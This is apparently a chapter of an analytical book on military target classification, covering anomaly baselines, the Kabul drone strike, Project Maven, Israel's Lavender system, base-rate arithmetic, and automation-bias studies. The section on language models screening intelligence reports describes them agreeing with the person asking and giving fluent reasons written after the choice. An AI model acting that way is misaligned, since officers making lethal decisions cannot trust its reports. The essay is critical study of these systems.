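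But the festival comes every year. If analysts compare the count only with earlier festival days, when the average was 56 and the standard deviation was 6, the score is (58 − 56) ÷ 6, or about 0.3, so 58 vehicles is unremarkable. The first calculation went wrong by treating ordinary days and festival days as one population.

The festival baseline has weaknesses too. Analysts who have watched a site for four years have only four festival days to work from, too few for a reliable standard deviation. Someone also has to know about the festival. Islamic festivals fall about 11 days earlier each year in the Western calendar, so a baseline that compares each June with the last would gradually miss them. An armed group could take advantage of the busier day. Ten trucks more than the usual festival count would bring the total to 66, which scores about 1.7 on the festival baseline, below the threshold.

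A system can also miss gradual changes. If it updates its baseline every week and an armed group adds one truck a week, the average rises with the traffic and the system may never raise an alarm. If analysts recorded the baseline during a curfew, the first market day after the curfew could look like a mobilisation.

False alarms also add up across sites. With a threshold of 3 and counts that follow a bell curve, an ordinary site has roughly a 0.14% chance of triggering a high-count alarm on any day. A command that watches 1,000 sites should expect one or two such alarms a day even if nothing unusual is happening. Real traffic fits a bell curve less neatly, so the true number would probably be higher.

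Anomaly detection is still useful because an unusual count can be a sensible reason to look again, but the count doesn't show what the vehicles are doing. Forty trucks a day carrying rockets would score zero if that were the compound's routine, even though 58 families visiting relatives scored 3.6. Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit, in *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, put detecting anomalies under "sensing" and treat working out an opponent's intentions as part of a separate task, understanding the situation. A data model should also keep anomalies separate from judgements about intent.

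A commander who sees "anomalous activity" on her screen should be able to find out what the system counted, how many days it used as its baseline, and which ones. Otherwise, she has no way to tell a military build-up from a holiday the engineers didn't know about.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. They followed one for about eight hours before the strike.

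The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts saw him stop at a building they associated with Islamic State, collect people and a bag, and load containers they took for explosives. Each act had an innocent explanation that the analysts could not see from the air. The New York Times reported in September that he had been driving colleagues, and carrying water home because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped when the government collapsed.

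The analysts had little to compare the driver's behaviour with. They had watched the car for only one day, too little to calculate a standard deviation. The city's routines had broken down two weeks earlier, so a baseline from July would have made much of Kabul look anomalous. In effect, they instead asked whether his behaviour was consistent with preparing a bomb, which it was, though it was also consistent with running errands.

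Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, much as the Navy's participants kept their first guess about an aircraft. He also found that video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the strike, although he thought it was easy to miss. He recommended that someone in the strike cell be assigned to challenge the team's assumptions.

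Military officials first cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried explosives, but later concluded that a propane tank had most likely caused it.

According to the public findings, people watched drone video and interpreted it with the help of intelligence reports. The findings do not attribute the mistake to a threat score, an anomaly detector or any other classification software, so the strike is not evidence that such software failed. But analysts could build the same faulty reasoning into software. If engineers had turned that day's reasoning into a rule that gave points for a white Corolla, a suspect address and heavy containers, Ahmadi would have scored highly on every cue, and the commander would have received the same wrong assessment sooner.

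## Training a model to recognise targets and setting its threshold

When engineers train a model, people mark examples and the software finds whatever features separate one kind from another. A lawyer can read and object to a rule that an engineer has written, such as one giving points for a white Corolla, but nobody writes such a rule for a trained model. Anyone who wants to know what "launcher" means in the model has to look at what the annotators marked as launchers.

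### How labels replace a rule

Training a model to find launchers in drone video takes roughly four steps. Somebody chooses the classes, such as "launcher", "armoured vehicle" and "civilian car". Annotators draw a box around each object in thousands of images and label it with a class. The software then repeatedly predicts the class of each object, compares its prediction with the label and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. Finally, engineers test the model on labelled images kept out of training.

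That test measures agreement with the annotators. If they marked every covered truck as a launcher, a model that does the same will get a perfect score, and nobody will discover the mistake until someone checks what is under the covers. Discarding every image on which two annotators disagree makes the data cleaner, but also removes the hard cases from the test, so the model will probably do worse in the field than it did on the test.

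Some objects fit none of the classes, such as the army water tanker. Many models handle every object by dividing a total of 1 among the classes they know. The model gives each class a raw score and converts it as follows:

share for a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose the tanker gets raw scores of 2.0 for "launcher", 0.6 for "armoured vehicle" and 0 for "civilian car". The shares are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, so with a threshold of 0.70 the tanker gets a yellow box as a launcher. If the engineers add a class for other vehicles, which scores 1.8, and the other raw scores stay the same, the launcher share drops to 0.45 and the box disappears, although the picture hasn't changed. The 0.72 meant only that the tanker looked more like a launcher than like an armoured vehicle or a civilian car.

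Other models score each class separately, so a tanker can score low on all of them. The model then draws no box around it, which is better than a wrong label unless the commander needed to know the tanker was there.

### What Maven learned to see

People labelled 150,000 images by hand to train the first Maven models, which looked for 38 classes of object. Suchman (2020) asks in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* what those classes were and how anyone decided what belonged in them. The Pentagon had not disclosed this, and it claimed that all 5,000 documents about Google's work on the project were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. One of her examples is the phrase "ISIS pickup truck", from a 2017 news article. An annotator can see a pickup truck in an image, but has to guess or use other information to label it "ISIS".

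*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong.

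Models also did worse in places unlike those in their training images. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models had not learned to cope with snow or Russian tanks. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans gathered more satellite images, including of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Retraining produces a new model, so test results from before the retraining don't show how well it works.

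The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data still emphasised deserts, and Maven's success rate was lower in other environments.

"Correct 60% of the time" could describe two different models. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers. One model finds 60 of them and marks nothing else. Another finds all 100 but also marks 67 ordinary trucks, so about 60% of its marks are right. With the first model a commander would miss 40 launchers, and with the second she might attack 67 trucks. A buyer therefore needs to know both the model's sensitivity, which is the share of real launchers it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its marks that are launchers.

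The 2024 figures are also too old to describe the models in use today. More recent evidence concerns the harder task of running target recognition on board drones. In her interview with Bateman, Manson said that attempts to do this had not succeeded. Models trained on data from the Indo-Pacific could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, as officials saw in a 2025 demonstration, but the algorithms arrived late and were difficult to fit onto many kinds of drone.

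### Lavender's training examples

An annotator often has even less evidence for labelling a person than for labelling a truck, because a photograph doesn't show membership of an armed group. The label usually comes from a file on the person, and its quality depends on why somebody opened that file.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, describes software that Israel's army used to score people in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Much of the article relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, engineers trained Lavender on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what those operatives had in common, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

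A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features that might raise a rating in a system like this: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. People who have fled their homes in a war may also change phones and addresses.

A source who had worked with the data science team objected that it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained Lavender on civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Such people are generally civilians, whom an enemy may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Labelling them as operatives made Lavender more likely to select other people who used their phones in the same way.

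The known operatives may also have been the wrong examples to train on. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If the training data came mostly from more senior men, the army trained the system to recognise senior operatives and then used it to look for junior ones. A model trained in Afghanistan and used in the Philippines would have a similar mismatch, but people could see that one in pictures.

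### A threshold that moved

Someone has to choose a cut-off before a rating can put anyone on a list. In a 2023 lecture, a colonel who ran the unit's AI centre said that his team ranked the results and set the threshold. According to B., the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, under constant pressure from above to supply more. He said that the number of people marked peaked at 37,000 and kept changing, because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broad, the machine also marked police and civil defence workers.

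About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 mistakes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

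A random sample was a sensible way to check Lavender's precision. If it contained 300 people, chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. But the result covered only the threshold, definition and month used in the check. When officers lowered the threshold, they added people with weaker scores, and the 90% figure no longer applied. The sample also couldn't show how many fighters Lavender had missed, because it included only people the system had flagged.

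The sources said the remaining check for junior suspects was whether the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups included no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. This check can catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man.

According to B., the most common error occurred when an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Better labels wouldn't fix this, because the model might be right about the phone's history even though someone else was now carrying it. Somebody would have to confirm who currently had the phone.

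B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a serious point, since grief and anger distort judgement. But in earlier wars the army had a third option, which was for an officer to build a case against each person from several pieces of evidence. That method was too slow for tens of thousands of names, which is one reason the decision to target every junior member mattered so much.

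The decision also made each mistake more deadly. The sources said that the army usually attacked these men at home and allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Wrongly labelling one man could therefore lead to the deaths of his whole household.

### The army's reply

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the IDF's denial that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm case by case. It also called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of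 the law.

The army's denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture, which described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The army may be distinguishing between software that ranks records and software that declares somebody a terrorist, but that distinction matters only if analysts actually examined each case. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

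### Who accepted the risk

The Washington Post published an investigation in December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous, and obtained documents. Its sources confirmed that Lavender scored people, and said its features also included being named in Hamas files. They said analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked without any corroboration.

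The Post's account of review time differs from the first account. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites, could take from three minutes to five hours. But another of its sources said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. Both accounts could be accurate for different units or weeks.

Citing the Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The Post's article, as reprinted, doesn't mention accepted confidence levels. It does support part of their argument, because people in the army, not software, must have halved the corroboration requirement. It gives less support to the claim about review times, since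 one source described checking only the target's sex.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, responsibility moves from the model to whoever set the threshold and decided how much evidence was required. That person may not have been senior. One of +972 Magazine's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

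The claim that the system used scoring is fairly well supported, since it appears in an officer's lecture as well as in two newsrooms' interviews. The 90% figure, the falling threshold and the 20-second check depend much more heavily on anonymous sources, and the two newsrooms may have interviewed some of the same people. These sources risked prosecution by talking, so they are less likely to have made things up casually, but each saw only part of the operation.

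### Other Israeli tools

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Post reported an example from a campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts estimated how many residents were still there by counting the phones connecting to a nearby mobile mast, then compared this estimate with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the estimate was 25% or less of that number, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

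Suppose 1,600 of a district's 4,000 residents, or 40%, remain. If half of those who remain are children without phones or adults whose phone batteries are flat, the software might count only 800 people and report 20%, and the commander would see green. A soldier told the Post that the crudeness of the method stunned him, and that phoning residents would have been slower but more accurate.

Other tools worked on narrower problems, some well suited to machines. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. According to a former officer, the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Analysts can see the fabric, so they can agree on the label and check a detection against later photographs.

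Hamas operatives used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't tell those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some tools couldn't interpret Arabic slang. Reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so even a commander who knew about the audit couldn't tell which findings to doubt.

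### What the threshold does to a population

How many innocent people a classifier flags depends on more than its error rates. It also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that belongs to the category before anyone runs the software. The formula for precision combines them:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

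The false positive rate is the share of non-members whom the model wrongly flags. Take an invented population of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, so the base rate is 3%. At a strict threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 of the 970,000 others. Of the 36,700 people on the list, 74% are fighters. (The total is close to the 37,000 reported for Lavender, but the inputs are made up and say nothing about Lavender's real error rates.)

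The model wrongly flags 1% of non-fighters, but they make up about a quarter of its list because they far outnumber fighters in the population. To reach 90% precision with the same sensitivity, the model would have to flag only about 0.3% of non-fighters.

Now suppose an officer who needs more targets lowers the threshold. Sensitivity rises to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%. The list grows to 77,000 people, of whom 28,500 (37%) are fighters. The change adds 40,300 names, but only 1,500 of them are fighters, so each extra fighter comes with about 26 people who aren't. The officer wouldn't see this on the screen, where the new names look like the old ones.

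In the last case, the officer restores the strict threshold, but the engineers widen the definition. They label as "members" another 20,000 people who work for the armed group's government but don't fight, such as clerks and rescue workers. If the model recognises them as well as it recognises fighters, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it now flags 45,000 members and 9,500 others.

| Choice | People flagged | Share who are "members" | Fighters flagged | Share who are fighters |
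|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, fighters only | 36,700 | 74% | 27,000 | 74% |
| Lower threshold, fighters only | 77,000 | 37% | 28,500 | 37% |
| Strict threshold, employees count as members | 54,500 | 83% | 27,000 | 50% |

An engineer who reported only precision would announce an improvement from 74% to 83%, even though the number of non-fighters on the list has nearly tripled, from 9,700 to 27,500, and the model hasn't found any more fighters. This would not involve falsifying anything, because the test counts a flagged clerk as a success if he is labelled a member.

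+972 Magazine describes the Lavender check in two ways. It reports in one passage that the sample showed 90% accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. If the checkers counted civil defence workers as affiliated, the share of fighters on the list could have been far below 90%. A legal adviser who hears "90% accurate" should ask what the checkers had to confirm before they marked a case as correct.

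The base rate also explains why a mediocre classifier may be acceptable in one place and not in another. Manson told Bateman that she had heard people planning for a war in the western Pacific argue that, if commercial ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything still there is hostile, so an algorithm that merely detects a vessel may be good enough. If 800 of 1,000 vessels are hostile, the looser of the two settings above flags 760 hostile ships and 10 others, so 99% of its detections are right, compared with 37% in the city. The argument depends on the civilian ships having left. If only 200 of the 1,000 vessels are hostile, precision falls to 83%, and no test of the algorithm would reveal the drop, because it comes from the change in the mix of ships.

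### Hitting accurately and identifying correctly

Suchman argues that claims about precise weapons confuse how accurately a weapon hits its designated target with how accurately that designation identifies people or things an armed force may lawfully attack. If a clerk who may not lawfully be attacked is designated as a target, a guided bomb that lands within two metres of the clerk's bed is accurate only in the first sense.

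She cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the bureau could identify 52 as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. The remaining 2,565, about 77%, were recorded as "other". Even if every missile hit where its operator aimed, these figures don't show whether most of the dead were lawful targets.

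The same confusion can also arise with a trained model, because its test score measures how well it matches its labels. In the example above, the 83% correctly measures how well the model matches the engineers' definition. Better cameras or bombs would not bring that definition closer to the law.

People who worked on Maven see more promise in the technology. Kraus reports that one team member blamed resistance at Google for the ten deaths in Kabul in August 2021, arguing that AI on the drone's camera feed would have prevented them. A vision model might have detected the child who appeared about two minutes before the strike. It would have been less likely to recognise that the containers held water, since containers of water and explosives can look the same from the air. An annotator labelling such images would have had the same trouble as the analysts.

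Suchman concludes that there is no technological solution to this problem. That seems right for people, whose lawful status depends on conduct and membership that sensors record only indirectly, but it is too strong for some objects. A tank is a military objective by nature, so a model that gets better at recognising tanks also gets better at identifying something an enemy may lawfully attack. The problem gets harder as legal status depends more on facts that sensors cannot record directly. A covered truck is harder to classify than a tank, and a man who has changed his phone is harder still.

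### Asking a language model for threats

A reviewer can ask for the labelled images used to train a vision model. Suppose instead that a staff officer gives a large language model 500 intelligence reports and asks which describe threats. Nobody has labelled any reports as threats for this purpose or written down what "threat" means.

The model still applies some definition of a threat. Its developers trained it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then trained it further on ratings of its answers. Its associations with the word "threat" come from news articles, manuals, legal judgments, thrillers and its raters' preferences. None of these is the command's guidance, and the developers couldn't write out the resulting definition if the command asked for it.

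Suppose a model screens three reports for an officer. In the first, the woman who runs the town's water supply tells a crowd that the army "will pay" for the damage to the wells. In the second, a dozen fighters are asleep in a barracks. In the third, a man is digging beside a road. The model might flag the first because the words are threatening and pass over the second because nothing happens in it, although the fighters are lawful targets and the administrator is not. Its answer on the third could depend on whether the preceding reports mentioned bombs. The officer receives a list with a fluent reason for each entry, but a reason written after the choice was made may not describe what produced it.

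The wording of the question can bias the result, since "Which of these describe threats?" implies that some do. Manson said in the interview that these models tend to agree with the person asking. The officer also sees no threshold. The officer could ask for a score out of ten, but like the air defence scores, it would not be a probability.

According to Manson, the language models in Maven speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find targets in imagery. GZERO Media (2026), citing her, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and about 5,000 with them. If 1% of those targets were wrong, staff would have 50 mistakes to find each day instead of 10.

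A language model that reads a whole conversation has a better chance of telling whether "watermelon" means a fruit or a bomb than older software that only searches for keywords. It will do less well with a code that two people agreed on recently, because they chose it to sound ordinary.

The officer can reduce these problems by writing the definition into her request, with examples of what to leave out and an answer for the model to give when a report contains too little information. Before relying on the list, she would need colleagues to classify a few hundred reports by hand, including doubtful ones, and check how often the model's answers match theirs and which reports it misses. She would have to repeat the check whenever the model or the wording changes. The work is slow, and officers spend much of it disagreeing about whether the man by the road belongs on the list.

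## Putting the classification before a person for approval

Officers who disagree about whether to list a man digging by a road as a threat may settle it by a vote. The commander who has to approve the list may then see only the man's entry, labeled "threat", with no sign that three of her seven officers objected. Her options depend on the evidence on her screen, the responses the software allows, and the number of entries she still has to review.

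### What a reviewer can do

Suppose the truck by the tree line reaches her as a proposed launcher. She has four possible answers:

- She can accept the category, and the entry moves on towards a strike.
- She can reject it. The system should then keep the entry and her reason, or the same truck may come back an hour later under a new number.
- She can ask for evidence, such as an earlier image of the truck without its tarpaulin. This takes time, and the truck may drive away.
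- She can reclassify it as a cargo truck or as unknown, if the data model has those values and she has permission to change the field.

Accepting is usually the quickest of the four answers. If the software requires a written reason for a rejection but not for an acceptance, a tired officer has a small incentive to accept every entry. A buyer can check for this by timing each answer on a demonstration copy.

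Armed forces often point to later reviews as a safeguard. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE, for example, says that Israel's army uses AI only in the intelligence-gathering phase, and that legal advisers later check both the facts and the law. Extra reviews help most when they bring in new evidence. A lawyer who reads the same record as the analyst may catch a legal mistake, but she probably won't discover that a suspect gave his phone to his brother.

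### How the screen shifts the burden of proof

The law requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. An approval screen can reverse this in practice by making the commander find reasons not to attack.

The clearest case is management by exception, in which the system acts unless the commander stops it in time, rather than waiting for her consent. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes the Patriot missile system this way and says that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. According to the British summary of the Tornado shooting, the crew had about a minute to decide, so the two figures may measure different things.

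Colour has a weaker effect. A commander glancing at 200 red frames could easily miss the broken outlines that distinguish suspect objects from hostile ones.

A ranked list shifts attention from whether to attack anything on it to what to attack first. It can also confuse importance with certainty. The truck might rank first because launchers are a high priority, even though its score of 0.72 barely passed the threshold. Separate columns for priority and confidence would show her that the top entry is also one of the least certain.

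Sometimes the evidence against a classification is available but takes too much work to use. Cummings notes that anyone on the USS Vincennes who doubted that Iran Air 655 was descending had to compare altitude readings from different moments and work out the change in their head or on paper, during a battle.

Warning reviewers about a bad system may not be enough. In Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman's *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants checked delivery routes from simulated systems that were 40% to 100% accurate. They trusted the less accurate systems less, but still did significantly worse whenever the system was imperfect, possibly because they started from its wrong answer. A reviewer could avoid that starting point by writing down her own judgement before seeing the system's, though the extra step would slow her down.

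### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as attacking a cargo truck because the system marked it as a launcher. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a real launcher because the system did not mark it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. An analyst who has seen three false detections in a morning may dismiss a fourth detection that is correct.

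Researchers knew about automation bias long before the current systems. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission despite contrary evidence that they could have checked. In a follow-up study using a flight simulator, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Cummings thought the bias would be a particular problem in command centres, where staff choose among many options under time pressure.

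She also feared that an interface could become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. Twenty years later, DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that confidence scores and validation steps can let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. This is plausible, but the gauge experiment didn't measure what leaders feel.

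Better models will not necessarily remove the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model's mistakes fall from 100 in every 1,000 nominations to 20, but reviewers who used to catch 80% of them now catch only 30%. The new model is still worth having, but the number of mistakes that get past reviewers falls only from 20 to 14, a 30% drop, while tests of the model alone would show an 80% drop.

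### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

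After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

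People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they did so after advice from an algorithm depended on what they knew about AI:

| Background in AI | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

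Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this account, people with no background distrust the algorithm, those with some background trust it too much, and experts are more balanced. But a switch can also correct a mistake. The drop among the most knowledgeable is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

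The other effects were small. Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, while harder rounds raised it by about 3.5. Each correct answer in the practice rounds lowered it by about one point. People's own experience of the task therefore affected switching at least as much as what the researchers told them about the adviser.

### West Point cadets and the public

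Most of those 9,000 people will never approve a target. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They compared the groups on the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

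| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting its correct answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages for wrong answers look low partly because the totals include rounds in which the algorithm was right. A separate analysis looked at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for AI background, practice scores, age and sex. The predicted chance of following the wrong advice was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake about half as often as the public.

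The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but their table seems to include rounds in which the two agreed from the start. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, so about 524 of those rounds should have involved one. The table has 516, nearly all of them. Because the study counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, a cadet who was already right and heard the algorithm agree would count as having rejected correct advice. The algorithm was right in about half the rounds, or 258, and the study counts 229 of those as aversion, even though cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. The true rate of aversion is probably far lower than 44%.

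The result on automation bias doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why the cadets did better, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. The public made almost no distinction between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which is fair if the description is true. But an officer who responds strongly to the words "extensively tested" could also trust a supplier's marketing too much.

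Both experiments probably understate the bias in real use, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In Maven, the yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks at the vehicle.

### Only two buttons

The sample screen in the cadet study offers two final answers, "Friendly Airplane" and "Enemy Airplane". Participants could not choose "civilian", "neutral" or "unknown", or ask for another image. "Unknown" would have been a sensible answer in the harder rounds, where the researchers completely hid one of the three identifying features so that nobody could verify the advice.

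These experiments therefore measure whether people trust a label, but can't show whether they would notice that none of the available labels fits. If Iran Air 655 had appeared in one, every participant would have had to call it friendly or enemy. A cadet who rejected the algorithm's "enemy" label would have scored well for independence, but would still have misidentified an Iranian airliner as an American military aircraft.

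A better test would include some aircraft that fit neither category and a third answer for them. Researchers could then see how often people use the third answer, and whether they use it less when the algorithm assigns one of the other two with high confidence. They could also put the third answer behind a menu for half the participants to measure how much the interface discourages its use.

### Where the speed figures come from

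In real operations, staff also have to get through a queue. Four figures come up often in discussions of Maven's speed, and each measures something different. One, about staffing, gained publicity when Palantir repeated it on an earnings call, as The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* reports.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS, on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran | Targets that US forces struck with Maven's help |
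| Minutes instead of hours or days | Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg | How long information takes to reach senior commanders |
| 20 people instead of 2,000 | Probasco, on exercises in 2023 and 2024 | The staff needed to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour | The Stack, quoting Probasco | A goal for firing units, which includes decisions not to attack |

None of these figures measures how long a person spends checking a target. CSIS calls the first figure a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but doesn't say which earlier operation it is using for comparison.

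The staffing figure has also changed in retelling. The original assessment, as quoted by CSIS, describes a hundredfold cut in staff, but Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting. The staff figure comes from exercises, where targeting errors don't kill anyone. It compares a cell of about 20 people with one that benefited from more than 2,000 staff, and it probably leaves out the annotators and engineers whose work the 20 relied on.

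A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each review can take much longer than that because many people can review targets at once. If each check takes 30 minutes, about 21 must be under way at any moment to keep up. Staff can also do much of the work before a war starts, as they normally do for deliberate targets. By contrast, the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each Lavender suspect was the length of the review itself.

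A better way to judge whether staff had enough time is to divide the work among them. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 checks take 500 hours. That is 25 hours each for 20 people, which is too long to finish in a day, but only 15 minutes each for 2,000 people. Finishing in one 12-hour shift would take about 42 people doing nothing else.

These calculations don't show what happened in Iran, because the 20 people were in an exercise and the 1,000 targets were in a war. Central Command may have had hundreds of reviewers who started months earlier. An overseer could find out by asking how many people checked targets, how long each check took, and how many of the targets were first nominated that day.

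### Whether speed costs rigour

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still validate the AI's labels. Its best evidence is a recollection by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. On a ten-hour job, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to 12 minutes, the job would take half an hour and the analyst would still have 18 minutes to think.

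Cukor is defending a programme he led, and his percentages sound like rough estimates, but he is right that speed need not reduce the time for analysis. Commanders who want more targets may still cut those 18 minutes. Gathering the reports may also have involved some judgement, because an analyst who fetches each one herself learns which are old or come from a weak source.

Several scholars think decision-support systems narrow human judgement. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that such software is simply an aid, and Kahn and colleagues cite them among those who warn that operators could become passive recipients of its output. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, judgement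 risks becoming procedural rather than reflective. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews both opportunities and problems, and concentrates on how people and machines interact. If that focus is right, testing the software alone will miss part of the danger.

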